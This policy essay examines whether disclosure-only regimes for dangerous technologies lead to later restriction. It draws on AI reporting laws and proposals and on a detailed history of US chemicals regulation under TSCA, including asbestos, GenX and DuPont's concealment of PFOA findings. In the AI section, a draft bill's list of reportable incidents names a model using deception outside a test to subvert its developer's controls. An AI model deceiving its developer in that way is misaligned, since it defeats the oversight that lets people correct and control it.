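# Do disclosure-only regimes for dangerous technologies enable later intervention?

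## How a report is supposed to become a restriction

Many laws require companies that make dangerous technologies to report what they know. In the United States, a chemical manufacturer must tell the government when it learns that a product may do serious harm, and a drug company must pass on reports of injured patients. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to report certain accidents. A disclosure-only regime requires reports or publication but gives the state no usable power to restrict the thing reported on. Its defenders usually describe it as a first stage, in which reports show whether the technology is dangerous so that restriction can follow if it is. The question is whether restriction does follow, and how soon.

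Disclosure mostly leads to restriction where a regulator already holds a power it can use on the day the report arrives. Agencies that could suspend a permit have acted within weeks, while those with no such power, or with one that procedure and the courts had made nearly useless, have taken years and sometimes decades as sales went on. Regulators have also often started late because companies knew of a danger long before they told anyone. Disclosure does some good even without restriction, because publicity embarrasses firms and gives later legislators something to work from. But a legislature has to grant the power to act separately, and by then it faces an industry with more to lose. The evidence is a handful of mostly American cases, enough to show how the process fails but too few to show how often.

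### The case for disclosure first

When a technology is new, its maker knows little about its dangers and the government knows less. A restriction written then can easily forbid harmless uses and miss harmful ones. A mistaken reporting requirement does less harm. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) points out that an agency can demand all "material" information without first understanding the technology, and that the company has to collect it. Disclosure also needs less political agreement than a ban. Legislators who disagree about whether the harms of police facial recognition outweigh its benefits can still require police departments to disclose it if they agree that the public should know.

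A decision-maker who puts off a choice that is hard to reverse can still make it later with better information, a benefit economists call option value. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, applied this idea to AI in comments to the White House science office and offered commercial spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for a fixed period from writing safety rules for the people aboard private spacecraft, unless a serious incident occurred. Meanwhile, operators had to tell passengers the risks in writing and disclose their vehicles' safety records. ICLE credits this restraint with an industry of reusable rockets and private space stations, which seems generous, since much of that industry carries no passengers. Congress has extended the period more than once, and in 2024 moved its end to 2028, so the stage when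 the agency can freely write these rules has yet to arrive.

Early alarm can also be wrong. Guha and colleagues describe the 2010 scare over synthetic biology, when a company announced a life form designed on a computer, Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that hobbyists would build plagues at home. A later study found that most hobbyists were still learning the basics.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, explained the theory for AI in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might well have missed them. Anthropic therefore backed laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical safety incidents, expecting that the evidence would later support better-targeted rules. The *Artificial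 Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, proposed something similar with a fixed term. The biggest developers would publish their safety frameworks, and for a three-year "learning period" states could not impose new duties on developers in four areas, including algorithmic discrimination and disclosure itself.

### The case against

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, made the opposing argument in 1980. He argued that early in a technology's life, when society could still control it, too little is known about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). One of his examples was the car. In 1908 its makers could have changed the design easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution that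 would have given them a reason to.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes between two things a government needs, knowledge of the risk and the capacity to act on it. Capacity includes legal authority, competent staff and political support. As knowledge grows, more firms and customers acquire a stake in the product, and support for control becomes harder to find. More evidence may not settle the matter either. The article cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where political pressure leads officials to interpret uncertain data in favour of a larger catch.

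The same article treats Collingridge's dilemma as a tendency with many exceptions. Regulators have eventually controlled most familiar pollutants, although advocates of control often fail in their first attempt or two. Late regulation counts as success only if the damage is gradual and reversible. Regulation was slower and more contentious when the harm came through a mechanism nobody had identified, as when chlorofluorocarbons thinned the ozone layer. The article also lists AI among technologies that are hard to regulate because they are so loosely defined that a rule covering the named technology can miss the risks.

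Amodei's essay is some evidence for this side. By June 2026 he judged that the risks had arrived, and he asked for a government power to block unsafe models, modelled on the FAA's authority over aircraft. The disclosure laws that Anthropic had supported did not include that power. Creating it would take a new statute, and Amodei complains in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act.

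A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a technology has a one in five chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, allowing it is worth 50; if it is dangerous, allowing it permanently does 200 of harm. Allowing it permanently is then worth nothing on average (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 0), the same as banning it at the start. Now suppose the government waits for reports and, if they show danger, stops the technology after it has done 20 of harm. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 = 36, which is the option value. But if danger leads to a restriction only with probability *q*, waiting is worth 36*q*, which is 9 when *q* is one in four and nothing when *q* is zero. If 180 of the 200 in harm occurs before anyone can respond, waiting is worth only 4, even if the regulator always acts. People who favour disclosure first are assuming that *q* is high and that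 there will be some warning before most of the harm occurs.

### From danger to restriction

*q* depends on a sequence of events, each possible only if the one before it happens. The company has to notice the danger and report it. Someone at the agency has to read the report and understand it. The agency has to decide that the danger warrants action and then act, and its action has to survive a challenge in court.

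A hypothetical company sells a floor sealant. In January 2030 its doctor finds liver damage in six of the forty workers who handle it. The company tells the regulator in July 2031, a toxicologist there recognises the pattern, and the agency decides on a ban, which it issues in January 2034 and a court upholds. A failure at any one of these steps would keep the sealant on sale, even if the others went well. If the company never tests its workers' blood, it has nothing to report. If its lawyers decide that six cases prove nothing, it doesn't report them. If the report arrives among 3,000 others and the agency has no toxicologist to read them, nobody recognises the pattern. If the agency must first prove that no milder rule would do, it may decide that the sealant is not worth five years of work. If the statute only lets the agency ask for a warning label, the company can refuse. A court can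 also overturn a ban, as a US appeals court did in 1991 with most of a federal ban on asbestos.

Modest failure rates at each of the six steps compound into a high overall failure rate. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, a real danger leads to a restriction only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In practice the steps are not independent, probably because a company has more reason to report promptly and fully to an agency that can stop its sales.

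Disclosure requires substantial resources once someone has to read and check the reports. Guha and colleagues give the example of nutrition labels. US regulators had largely given up testing random samples of food, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend mostly on the food industry. Government agencies have also struggled to report on themselves. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their own uses of AI, but at best half of the agencies with such uses published a list. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in laws on AI training data. Some rules require information that cannot serve their stated purpose, the means of checking compliance are limited, and the information companies do disclose may not change anyone's behavior.

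Two studies of finance that Guha and colleagues cite suggest when enforcement matters most. Christensen, Hail and Leuz found that the benefits of new accounting disclosures appeared mainly in places that tightened enforcement at the same time. Honigsberg found that hedge fund disclosures brought benefits without enforcement where their readers were sophisticated. People who live beside a chemical plant depend more on the state than such investors do, because they usually cannot leave the way an investor can move money elsewhere.

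### A scale of regimes

Reporting laws differ most in what the agency can do once it has read a bad report.

| Regime | What the agency can do about a danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Publish the information and leave the response to customers, neighbours and legislators | The US register of toxic emissions |
| Reports plus a power too hard to use | Restrict the product in theory, under a burden of proof that defeats most attempts | US chemicals law before its 2016 reform |
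| Reports plus weak intermediate powers | Request a warning, ask for more data, fine a late report | US drug labels before 2007, when the regulator could request a new warning but had no direct power to order one |
| Reports plus a permit | Suspend permission to operate | California's permits for driverless cars |

A permit matters chiefly because it shifts the burden of proof. An agency normally has to show that a product is dangerous before it can stop sales, but if the company needs a permit, the agency can often stop the activity first, and the company then has to show that it is safe to resume.

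Guha and colleagues sort the options by what a company must do. Disclosure gives information to the public. Registration gives it to the government, generally before the company may operate. Licensing requires official permission to operate, and auditing requires someone to check the system against set criteria. They find problems with all four. The criteria for registration may not track risk. Licensing needs standards that hold across very different uses, and it may protect existing firms, which is a reason for some caution when a leading developer such as Anthropic asks for it. They describe auditing as effective but expensive, and it fails if the auditor is not independent. The categories also overlap, since a costly disclosure duty will keep small firms out much as a licence would.

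Some proposals would tighten AI law in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a process in which developers first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually may need approval before they begin. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious federal bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models, one of them through a full licensing system.

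Almost no regime is strictly disclosure-only. The spaceflight law that ICLE recommends as an example of patience left the FAA with launch licences, accident investigations and the exception for serious incidents. Ball's draft would let the Federal Trade Commission pursue a developer that failed to publish its framework, but it would give no agency power over a model whose published test results are alarming. Older laws also stay in force. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expected that some reports of AI accidents could lead to action under authority regulators already have.

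A later ban is poor evidence that disclosure-only law enables intervention if the agency already had a strong power to restrict the technology. But a legal power matters little if the agency can't use it. Any comparison therefore has to establish, for each case, what the agency could in practice have done when it read the report.

### Two measures of delay

Reporting delay is the time between a company learning of a danger and the regulator being told. Action delay is the time between the regulator being told and the first binding restriction. For the invented sealant, the reporting delay is eighteen months and the action delay is thirty. The two delays have different remedies. A long reporting delay suggests a need for investigative power, meaning authority to demand documents, data or access that the company has not volunteered, and for penalties that deter companies from staying silent.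 A long action delay suggests a problem with the agency's powers, staffing or burden of proof.

Choosing the start and end dates for measuring the delay takes some judgement. Companies learn in stages, so the fairest start date is that of the earliest record in which responsible staff recognised a serious danger, which is usually later than the first odd result. A voluntary withdrawal may protect people, but it doesn't end the delay because it isn't a binding restriction. A rule that a court annuls before it takes effect doesn't end the delay either.

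These measures can prove only so much, partly because there are few cases. AI adds very little history, since California passed its law only in 2025 and the incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are recent. Failures are also much better documented than successes. When a company reports a hazard and quietly drops the product after a call from the agency, nobody sues and no committee holds a hearing, so the known cases probably understate how often disclosure works. An absence of disasters, however, is weak evidence that disclosure works. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that a low death toll does not show that anyone has a rare catastrophe under control.

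Hindsight also distorts the record. A lawsuit brings up the one memo that turned out to be right, but at the time that memo may have sat in a file with dozens of other worries that came to nothing. Readers who know the outcome will also find it clearer than its first readers could have. Because some worries come to nothing, a long action delay is not always a mistake. In a case like the synthetic biology scare, slowness was the right response. The histories are better evidence of which step failed, because letters, filings and court records often establish that directly, and the finding does not depend on the case being typical.

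### What an AI developer could report

With AI, a developer can report before the product exists. A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which computers gradually adjust to fit a body of data. This process is called a training run, and for the largest models it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the data, then by six. A trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments come to about 10^26 operations, a threshold in several laws. Bommasani and colleagues use "foundation model" for a general-purpose model that can support many applications, and "frontier model" for the most capable of these. Legislators often define frontier models by compute because a developer can estimate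 it before training starts. However, compute is a rough guide to danger. Guha and colleagues note that better methods can give smaller models similar abilities, so a fixed threshold goes out of date.

A developer could give notice of a planned training run, stating the compute, expected abilities and security arrangements, and later report test results and accidents. Under Ball's draft, critical safety incidents include the theft of an unreleased model's parameters, a model's use of deception outside a test to subvert its developer's controls, and the first time a model reaches a danger threshold that the developer has set. Some of the most relevant facts concern models that the public never sees. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes reports on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and oversight of models that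 companies use in-house. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Outsiders can check only part of what a developer reports. Shen and colleagues point out that questioning a finished model will not reveal, for example, whether people consented to the use of their data in training. A regulator must either take the developer's word on such points or have the authority to inspect its records.

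## Industrial chemicals: risk notices under the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 governs most industrial chemicals in the United States, such as solvents, paints and the additives in plastics. Other laws cover pesticides, medicines, food and cosmetics. The Act has always allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers it, to ban chemicals, so it was never formally a disclosure-only regime. But in the Act's first forty years, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and a court struck down most of the broadest ban. Over the same period, companies sent the agency thousands of notices about dangers they had found.

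The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Act repeatedly between 1994 and 2013. It kept finding that EPA had to show that a chemical posed a risk but lacked good legal means of getting the evidence.

### How the Act worked before 2016

Under section 5, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days in advance. The notice identified the chemical, described how the company would make it, estimated volumes and uses, and included any test results the company had. The company did not have to run tests first, and according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), only about 15% of these notices contained health or safety test data. EPA mostly judged new chemicals by comparing their molecules with those of tested chemicals. If EPA lacked data and thought a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, it could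 limit or forbid production until it received the data. If EPA did nothing, the company could start production when the 90 days ended.

Section 8 let EPA write rules requiring companies to keep records on chemicals already on sale and hand over existing studies of them. Section 8(e) applied even without such a rule. If a company obtained information reasonably supporting the conclusion that its chemical presented a substantial risk, it had to send EPA a substantial risk notice immediately.

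That duty covered only what a company already knew, and it gave companies no reason to run tests, which could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies generally did not have to submit studies showing that a chemical was harmless, although EPA staff wanted to use such studies to improve their predictions.

Section 4 let EPA order companies to test a chemical. Section 6 let EPA restrict a chemical that presented an unreasonable risk, using measures that ranged from a warning label to a complete ban. The Act did not define "unreasonable", and EPA officials took the word to require an extensive weighing of costs and benefits.

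### The circularity in section 4

Before EPA could order a test, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The risk finding was circular, because EPA needed evidence of risk before it could demand such evidence. EPA might be able to make that finding for a solvent that resembled a known carcinogen, but probably not for one unlike anything it had studied, so a lack of information about a chemical made testing harder to require.

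Under the exposure finding, a chemical in wide use could qualify for testing without any sign that it was toxic. But EPA had to estimate how many workers and consumers were exposed, whether they inhaled the chemical or absorbed it through the skin, and how much they took in over what period. Companies did not always volunteer what they knew. EPA might therefore have to write one rule under section 8 to get the exposure data, which could take months or years, and then a second rule under section 4 to order the test.

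EPA officials told GAO in 2005 that it took between two and ten years to finish a rule requiring companies to test a chemical. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a 2013 testimony to Congress, put the figure at three to five years, plus two to two and a half years for the companies to do the tests. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2005, EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of them.

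EPA also reviewed existing chemicals internally without new tests, but slowly. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) reports that EPA had reviewed about 1,200 chemicals and was reviewing roughly 100 more a year. EPA considered more than 16,000 chemicals to be of potential concern because of their structure and the amounts produced, and reviewing that many at the same rate would have taken about 160 years.

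From 1979 the agency instead negotiated voluntary testing agreements with companies, until a federal court in New York ruled in 1984 that it could not substitute them for rules for chemicals that a government committee had designated for testing. The agency then devised a more formal kind of agreement, which it believed it could enforce, and had used it for about 60 chemicals by 2005.

In 1998 EPA studied the public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. Only 7% had results for all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behaviour, and 43% had none. Companies volunteered to supply basic data on about 2,800 such chemicals through a programme that began that year. Voluntary cooperation therefore covered many more chemicals than compulsion had, which is a point in favour of a lighter approach. However, in 2005 companies were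 still unwilling to supply the data for about 300 high-volume chemicals, and EPA could compel it only through a test rule. The new data also did not change who bore the burden of proof for a restriction.

### Five restrictions, or nine

In its 1994 report, GAO counted nine chemicals that EPA had regulated under the Act, but in later reports it counted five. The 1994 count also included four new chemicals, all ingredients of metalworking fluid. In 1984 EPA prohibited adding nitrites and similar substances to fluids containing these chemicals, because the mixture formed a compound that caused cancer in laboratory animals. The other five were existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and the count was still five in 2013.

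Even five overstates how often EPA found a danger in an existing chemical and used the Act to deal with it.

| Substance | What EPA restricted | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) | Manufacture, distribution, use and disposal | Congress ordered the restriction in the Act itself |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | Use in aerosol cans | EPA phased out other uses later under the Clean Air Act |
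| Dioxin | Land disposal of one type by one manufacturer | Other companies only had to notify EPA before disposing of it |
| Asbestos | Almost all products | A court struck down most of the rule |
| Hexavalent chromium | Use in commercial cooling towers | EPA's air office asked for the rule because it would be cheaper to enforce than one under the Clean Air Act |

An earlier GAO review, from 1991, found that EPA had taken no regulatory action on three other chemicals it had judged dangerous on the basis of tests: cyclohexanone, ethylhexanoic acid and octylphenol. More than 839,000 workers came into contact with cyclohexanone, which harmed the embryos and fetuses of laboratory animals. EPA officials replied that the risks were not "unreasonable" and that they used a high threshold. GAO asked the agency to write down criteria for that threshold, but officials said they could not because each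 case was too different.

These decisions may have been right, since a solvent can harm animals at doses higher than any worker will receive. But without written criteria, neither Congress nor the public could tell whether the agency had judged soundly or was reluctant to start a difficult rule.

### Asbestos

Asbestos should have been the easiest chemical to ban, because EPA had more scientific evidence of harm from it than from almost any other industrial substance. The agency began considering a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 health studies, and concluded that no level of exposure was known to be safe. In February 1985 it announced that it would give up the effort and refer asbestos to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. Congress and environmental groups objected, and EPA suspended the referral a month later. In 1989 it issued a rule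 phasing out almost all asbestos products.

Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court based its decision on the Act's requirements that EPA choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would adequately protect people and that it support its choice with "substantial evidence". *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2009), testimony for GAO, explains that "substantial evidence" is a stricter standard than the usual one for federal rules, under which courts consider only whether the agency acted arbitrarily.

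EPA had not calculated how much risk would remain under rules milder than a ban, because it believed any exposure could kill. The court held that EPA should have started with the mildest option in the Act, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter option only if the milder one was inadequate. EPA also had to consider the substitutes available for each use, and where none existed it faced a "tough burden" in justifying a ban. GAO noted in 1994 that a chemical can have a hundred or more uses. If EPA had to compare five options for each of a hundred uses, it would need 500 cost-benefit analyses before it could ban the chemical.

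The court estimated that the bans on some products would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over thirteen years. This was a serious objection, because a regulator that ignored such figures would waste resources that could save more people elsewhere. But beyond requiring EPA to drop the least cost-effective bans, the ruling set a procedure that made every broad ban slow and uncertain, including those that would have been worth the cost.

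The court left in place a ban on asbestos products that were no longer in commerce. The rule's first stage, which covered goods such as asbestos clothing and vinyl floor tile, had taken effect in August 1990. So EPA had to ask the court what the decision meant for those products (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992).

Nakayama (1992) cites a trade report, published a week after the ruling, in which environmentalists called the decision proof that the Act could not control chemicals. EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that the agency would most likely not attempt comprehensive bans or restrictions under section 6 again. When Stephenson testified in 2009, the agency had not completed any restriction under that section since the ruling. By then the European Union and a number of other countries had banned all or almost all asbestos products.

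The ruling explains only part of this inaction. EPA had rarely used section 6 in the fifteen years before the ruling and had already tried to hand regulation of asbestos to other agencies. The court returned parts of the rule for reconsideration, so the agency could have done the missing analyses and tried again. It seems to have decided that another decade of work with an uncertain outcome was a poor use of its staff.

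EPA knew the danger before it started work on asbestos, so a better reporting law would have made no difference. Of the two delays, this was almost entirely action delay.

### What happened to the notices

For several years after 2018, the public could not see most of the substantial-risk notices, and many EPA staff could not easily find them.

EPA posted 481 notices in 2017 and 569 in 2018 on ChemView, its public chemicals database, but then nearly stopped posting them. In late 2021, The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* reported that the agency had received at least 1,240 reports since January 2019 and had published one. The reports described harms that included cancer, eye corrosion and damage to the brain and nervous system. One EPA scientist said the reports were "just going into a black hole". That scientist and a colleague, who both spoke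 anonymously, said the reports went into an internal database that was hard to search, and not into the databases that risk assessors used most.

EPA disputed this and said that staff promptly reviewed every notice. It conceded that the internal database could be "cumbersome" and blamed the gap in publication on a lack of money and staff. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021) reports that, according to the agency, the employee who updated the website had also retired, and the law did not require EPA to keep it up to date. To see a new notice immediately, people had to visit the agency's headquarters in Washington.

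In 2019, some of the staff who entered notices into the public database moved to work on an online tool that let chemical companies track their applications for approval. EPA acknowledged giving the tool priority but denied moving money to it specifically from the notices. Companies were waiting for decisions on their applications, but nobody outside the agency could press for a particular notice because nobody outside knew what it contained.

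The figure of 1,240 turned out to be low. EPA (2022) announced that it had published more than 3,300 notices from January 2019 to December 2021 and would post new ones almost as they arrived. That is about 1,100 notices a year, or 21 a week. A small team of toxicologists assigned to the task could probably read that many.

Posting a notice online does not ensure that anyone at the agency reads it. EPA (2025) described a second backlog, of notices that staff had yet to review and send to the right offices. In October 2025 the agency said it had cleared more than 3,000 of these and had flagged 920 as high interest. About 65 contacts across the agency now receive alerts, and an automated system sends weekly updates. EPA credited the Trump administration and said the backlog had grown over the previous four years, although publication had stopped during Trump's first term.

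Almost a third of the backlog contained information that another part of the agency had reason to see. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 assurance that staff promptly reviewed every notice. The flags show only that someone has received the notices. EPA did not announce any restrictions when it reported the 920 flags.

One such delay involved GenX, which DuPont introduced to replace PFOA, an older compound whose makers had known of its dangers long before EPA did. Between 2006 and 2013 DuPont sent EPA 16 substantial risk notices about GenX, reporting cancers and reproductive problems in laboratory tests. The notices were in the public database, but EPA appeared to be unaware of them when The Intercept wrote about them in 2016. A 2009 consent order with EPA required DuPont to capture most emissions from making GenX, but the chemical still reached the drinking water of more than a million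 people in North Carolina. In October 2021, more than 15 years after the first notice, EPA concluded in an assessment based largely on those notices that GenX was very toxic. The assessment was a step towards advice on drinking water and did not itself impose any restrictions.

DuPont's notices eventually proved useful. Without them, EPA would have had to commission the studies itself or go without. But the failure came after EPA received the notices, when someone had to read them and recognise what they meant.

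Confidentiality weakened the notices further. The Intercept reports that for decades companies routinely removed the chemical's name from a notice by claiming it as a business secret, until EPA began reviewing such claims in 2010. Customers and neighbours cannot act on a notice that an unnamed substance causes cancer. Companies also claimed confidentiality in other filings under the Act. About 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information that the company called confidential, and state regulators generally could not see it even when they wanted it for emergency planning. EPA challenged only about 14 confidentiality claims a year for health and safety studies. Companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged, so many of the others were probably unjustified too.

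### Where EPA had more success

EPA did better with chemicals not yet on the market. By 2005 its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%. Companies withdrew their notices for more than 1,600, sometimes after EPA indicated that it planned to require tests or controls. EPA issued orders for more than 1,200, requiring protective measures in the workplace, toxicity tests once production reached a certain level, or both. It required a new notice for about 570 before anyone used the chemical in a significant new way.

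These figures somewhat overstate the programme's effect. About half of all notices concern chemicals that never reach the market for various reasons, so some companies gave up products they would have abandoned anyway. Many of the orders required only measures such as gloves and training. EPA also judged most new chemicals with models, which one study found highly accurate in predicting toxicity to trout but wrong about a quarter of the time in predicting effects on algae growth. Nobody knows how many dangerous chemicals passed the review.

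Even so, the contrast with five restrictions among 62,000 existing chemicals is large, although the same agency was applying the same Act. The law let EPA act on a new chemical if the risk *might* be unreasonable and the data were too thin to tell, so missing data counted against the company rather than against the agency, as it did for existing chemicals. A dispute with EPA also delayed production of a new chemical, while the maker of an existing one could keep selling it throughout.

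Timing offers a second explanation. New chemicals had no customers or workforce yet, which should have made them easier to control, as Collingridge argued. Timing and the legal standard probably both mattered, but the record cannot separate their effects. EPA got results at the stage when it knew least about the chemical, which weakens the case for waiting for evidence before restricting anything.

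EPA's defenders can also point out that the government had other tools besides the Act. Section 9 directed the agency to prefer other laws where they could reduce a risk sufficiently, and the agency usually treated the Act as a way to fill gaps between them. By 1994 its toxics office had referred essentially every risk it identified in existing chemicals to other EPA offices or other agencies. Counting only restrictions under the Act therefore understates what the government did about chemicals. For example, it regulated most uses of CFCs under clean air law.

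EPA kept no count of referrals to its own offices, so it is unclear how many led to action. It had formally referred chemicals to other agencies only four times. Three referrals went to OSHA about workplace hazards, and the fourth asked the Food and Drug Administration to deal with dioxin in paper food packaging. Officials told GAO that the formal procedure was not very effective, partly because other agencies had their own priorities. GAO also found that regulation of toxic chemicals under the other laws had been slow and had covered few of those in use. Those laws mostly limited releases and exposure, whereas only the Act could stop production.

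States restricted some chemicals that the federal government had not. Stephenson gives the example of phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, which California restricted in toys in a 2007 law. Congress took similar action a year later.

### The 2016 amendments

GAO recommended in 1994 that Congress reduce EPA's burden of proof. In 2005 it made related recommendations, asking Congress to give EPA broader powers to order tests. The web page for GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) marks those recommendations as implemented because members had introduced bills containing such changes, but the bills did not become law. Congress amended the Act in June 2016, 22 years after GAO's first recommendation and nearly 25 after the asbestos ruling.

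The amendments removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome restriction. EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, which it weighs only when it chooses how to restrict the chemical. Under section 4, EPA can now order a test without writing a rule, and when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, it no longer has to show first that the chemical may be dangerous. A company must now wait for EPA to reach a decision before it starts making a new chemical, and can no longer start just because 90 days have passed.

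Congress also made the review of existing chemicals compulsory and set deadlines. EPA has up to a year to decide whether a chemical is a high priority and up to three and a half years to evaluate it. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it normally has two years to issue a final rule, with extensions of up to two more. EPA can therefore take eight and a half years to issue a rule without missing a deadline. Some rules then give companies several more years to comply. Congress kept the requirement for substantial evidence, which GAO had suggested replacing, so courts could still examine EPA's reasoning closely.

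In 2024 alone, EPA issued five rules restricting existing chemicals under section 6, as many as in the Act's first forty years. They covered chrysotile asbestos, methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. EPA had long known about the hazards of these substances, so the increase in rules after the law changed is good evidence that the old burden of proof had been holding the agency back.

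The chrysotile rule, issued in March 2024, banned the remaining uses of the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Some chlorine plants have up to twelve years to stop using it. EPA had begun considering an asbestos ban 45 years before the rule. During that time, lawsuits, other regulations and the fear of liability had driven asbestos out of most products, so the rule came after most of the harm it might have prevented. The rule also does not cover older asbestos in buildings, which Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, describes as still unregulated.

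### The courts and Congress in 2026

Chemical companies challenged the new rules, as they had the 1989 ban, and two of the cases reached the appeals court that had decided *Corrosion Proof Fittings*.

Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint strippers and many industrial processes. In May 2024, EPA issued a rule that prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the rest under strict controls. An appellate court struck down the rule on September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The judges rejected EPA's legal and evidentiary basis for the rule and sent the matter back to the agency (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). They also vacated EPA's finding that the solvent presents an unreasonable risk (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Companies no longer have to comply with the rule's prohibitions or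 exposure limits, and EPA must justify its conclusions about the danger again before it can replace them.

The asbestos rule survived, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, decided on November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had properly shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles a party to sue. Industry groups had argued that the ban went too far, while a union and public health groups had argued that it did not go far enough. EPA had not initially raised standing, so the court did so itself a few days before the hearing. Gelman, a lawyer who represents injured workers, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal.

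EPA issued the two rules within six weeks of each other under the same amended section. The court struck down one after examining its substance and never examined the substance of the other. In a footnote, the asbestos judges described the methylene chloride rule as similar and declined to discuss what *East Fork* would mean for future challenges. The amendments have clearly made it easier for EPA to issue a restriction. It is still uncertain whether they have made a restriction much easier to defend, and a company deciding whether to challenge one has good reason to do so.

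Congress may change the Act again. In the summer of 2026, while a Senate proposal to overhaul it was pending, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged senators not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). After the November elections, Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, expected the outgoing Congress to do little more than possibly renew the fees companies pay under the Act. Any larger changes would fall to the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

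## PFOA: what companies knew before the regulator did

DuPont sent EPA its findings about GenX, and the agency overlooked them. With PFOA, DuPont kept some of its most important findings to itself for almost twenty years. EPA got them from a lawyer who was suing the company.

PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) is a synthetic compound that DuPont used from 1951 to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. 3M invented PFOA and supplied it to DuPont, and also made a close relative, PFOS, for its stain repellent Scotchgard. Both belong to a family called PFAS, whose carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that the chemicals persist in the environment indefinitely. The human body takes more than four years to get rid of half the PFOA in it, so people who drink a little every day accumulate it.

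### What the companies found

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents to reconstruct what DuPont knew. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in the blood of workers at the plant. That year 3M abandoned a study of PFOS in monkeys after 20 days because every exposed animal had died. According to a New York Times article on the later litigation (Rich, 2016), both companies knew as early as 1976 that PFOA was in American blood banks.

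In March 1981, 3M told DuPont that some rat pups had damaged eyes after their mothers received PFOA. DuPont then looked at its own pregnant workers. One mother had 78 parts per billion (ppb) of PFOA in her blood, and her baby's umbilical cord blood contained 55 ppb. Two of seven babies had eye defects. DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit but told neither EPA nor the plant's neighbours. Seven births are too few to prove that PFOA caused the defects, and later studies could not reproduce the eye damage in rats, but the cord blood still showed that PFOA passes from mother to fetus in humans.

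In March 1982, DuPont told EPA that PFOA crosses the placenta in rats but left out the human evidence it already had, according to EPA's complaint. The complaint is attached to *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo in which the agency's head of enforcement recommended settling the case.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from homes, shops and public fountains near the plant, and the samples contained PFOA. Executives met that May to consider whether to stop using it, control its emissions, or continue without controls. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. According to estimates in a memo of the meeting, stopping would endanger $100 million to $200 million a year in profit, while an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. DuPont kept using PFOA without the incinerator and more than doubled production.

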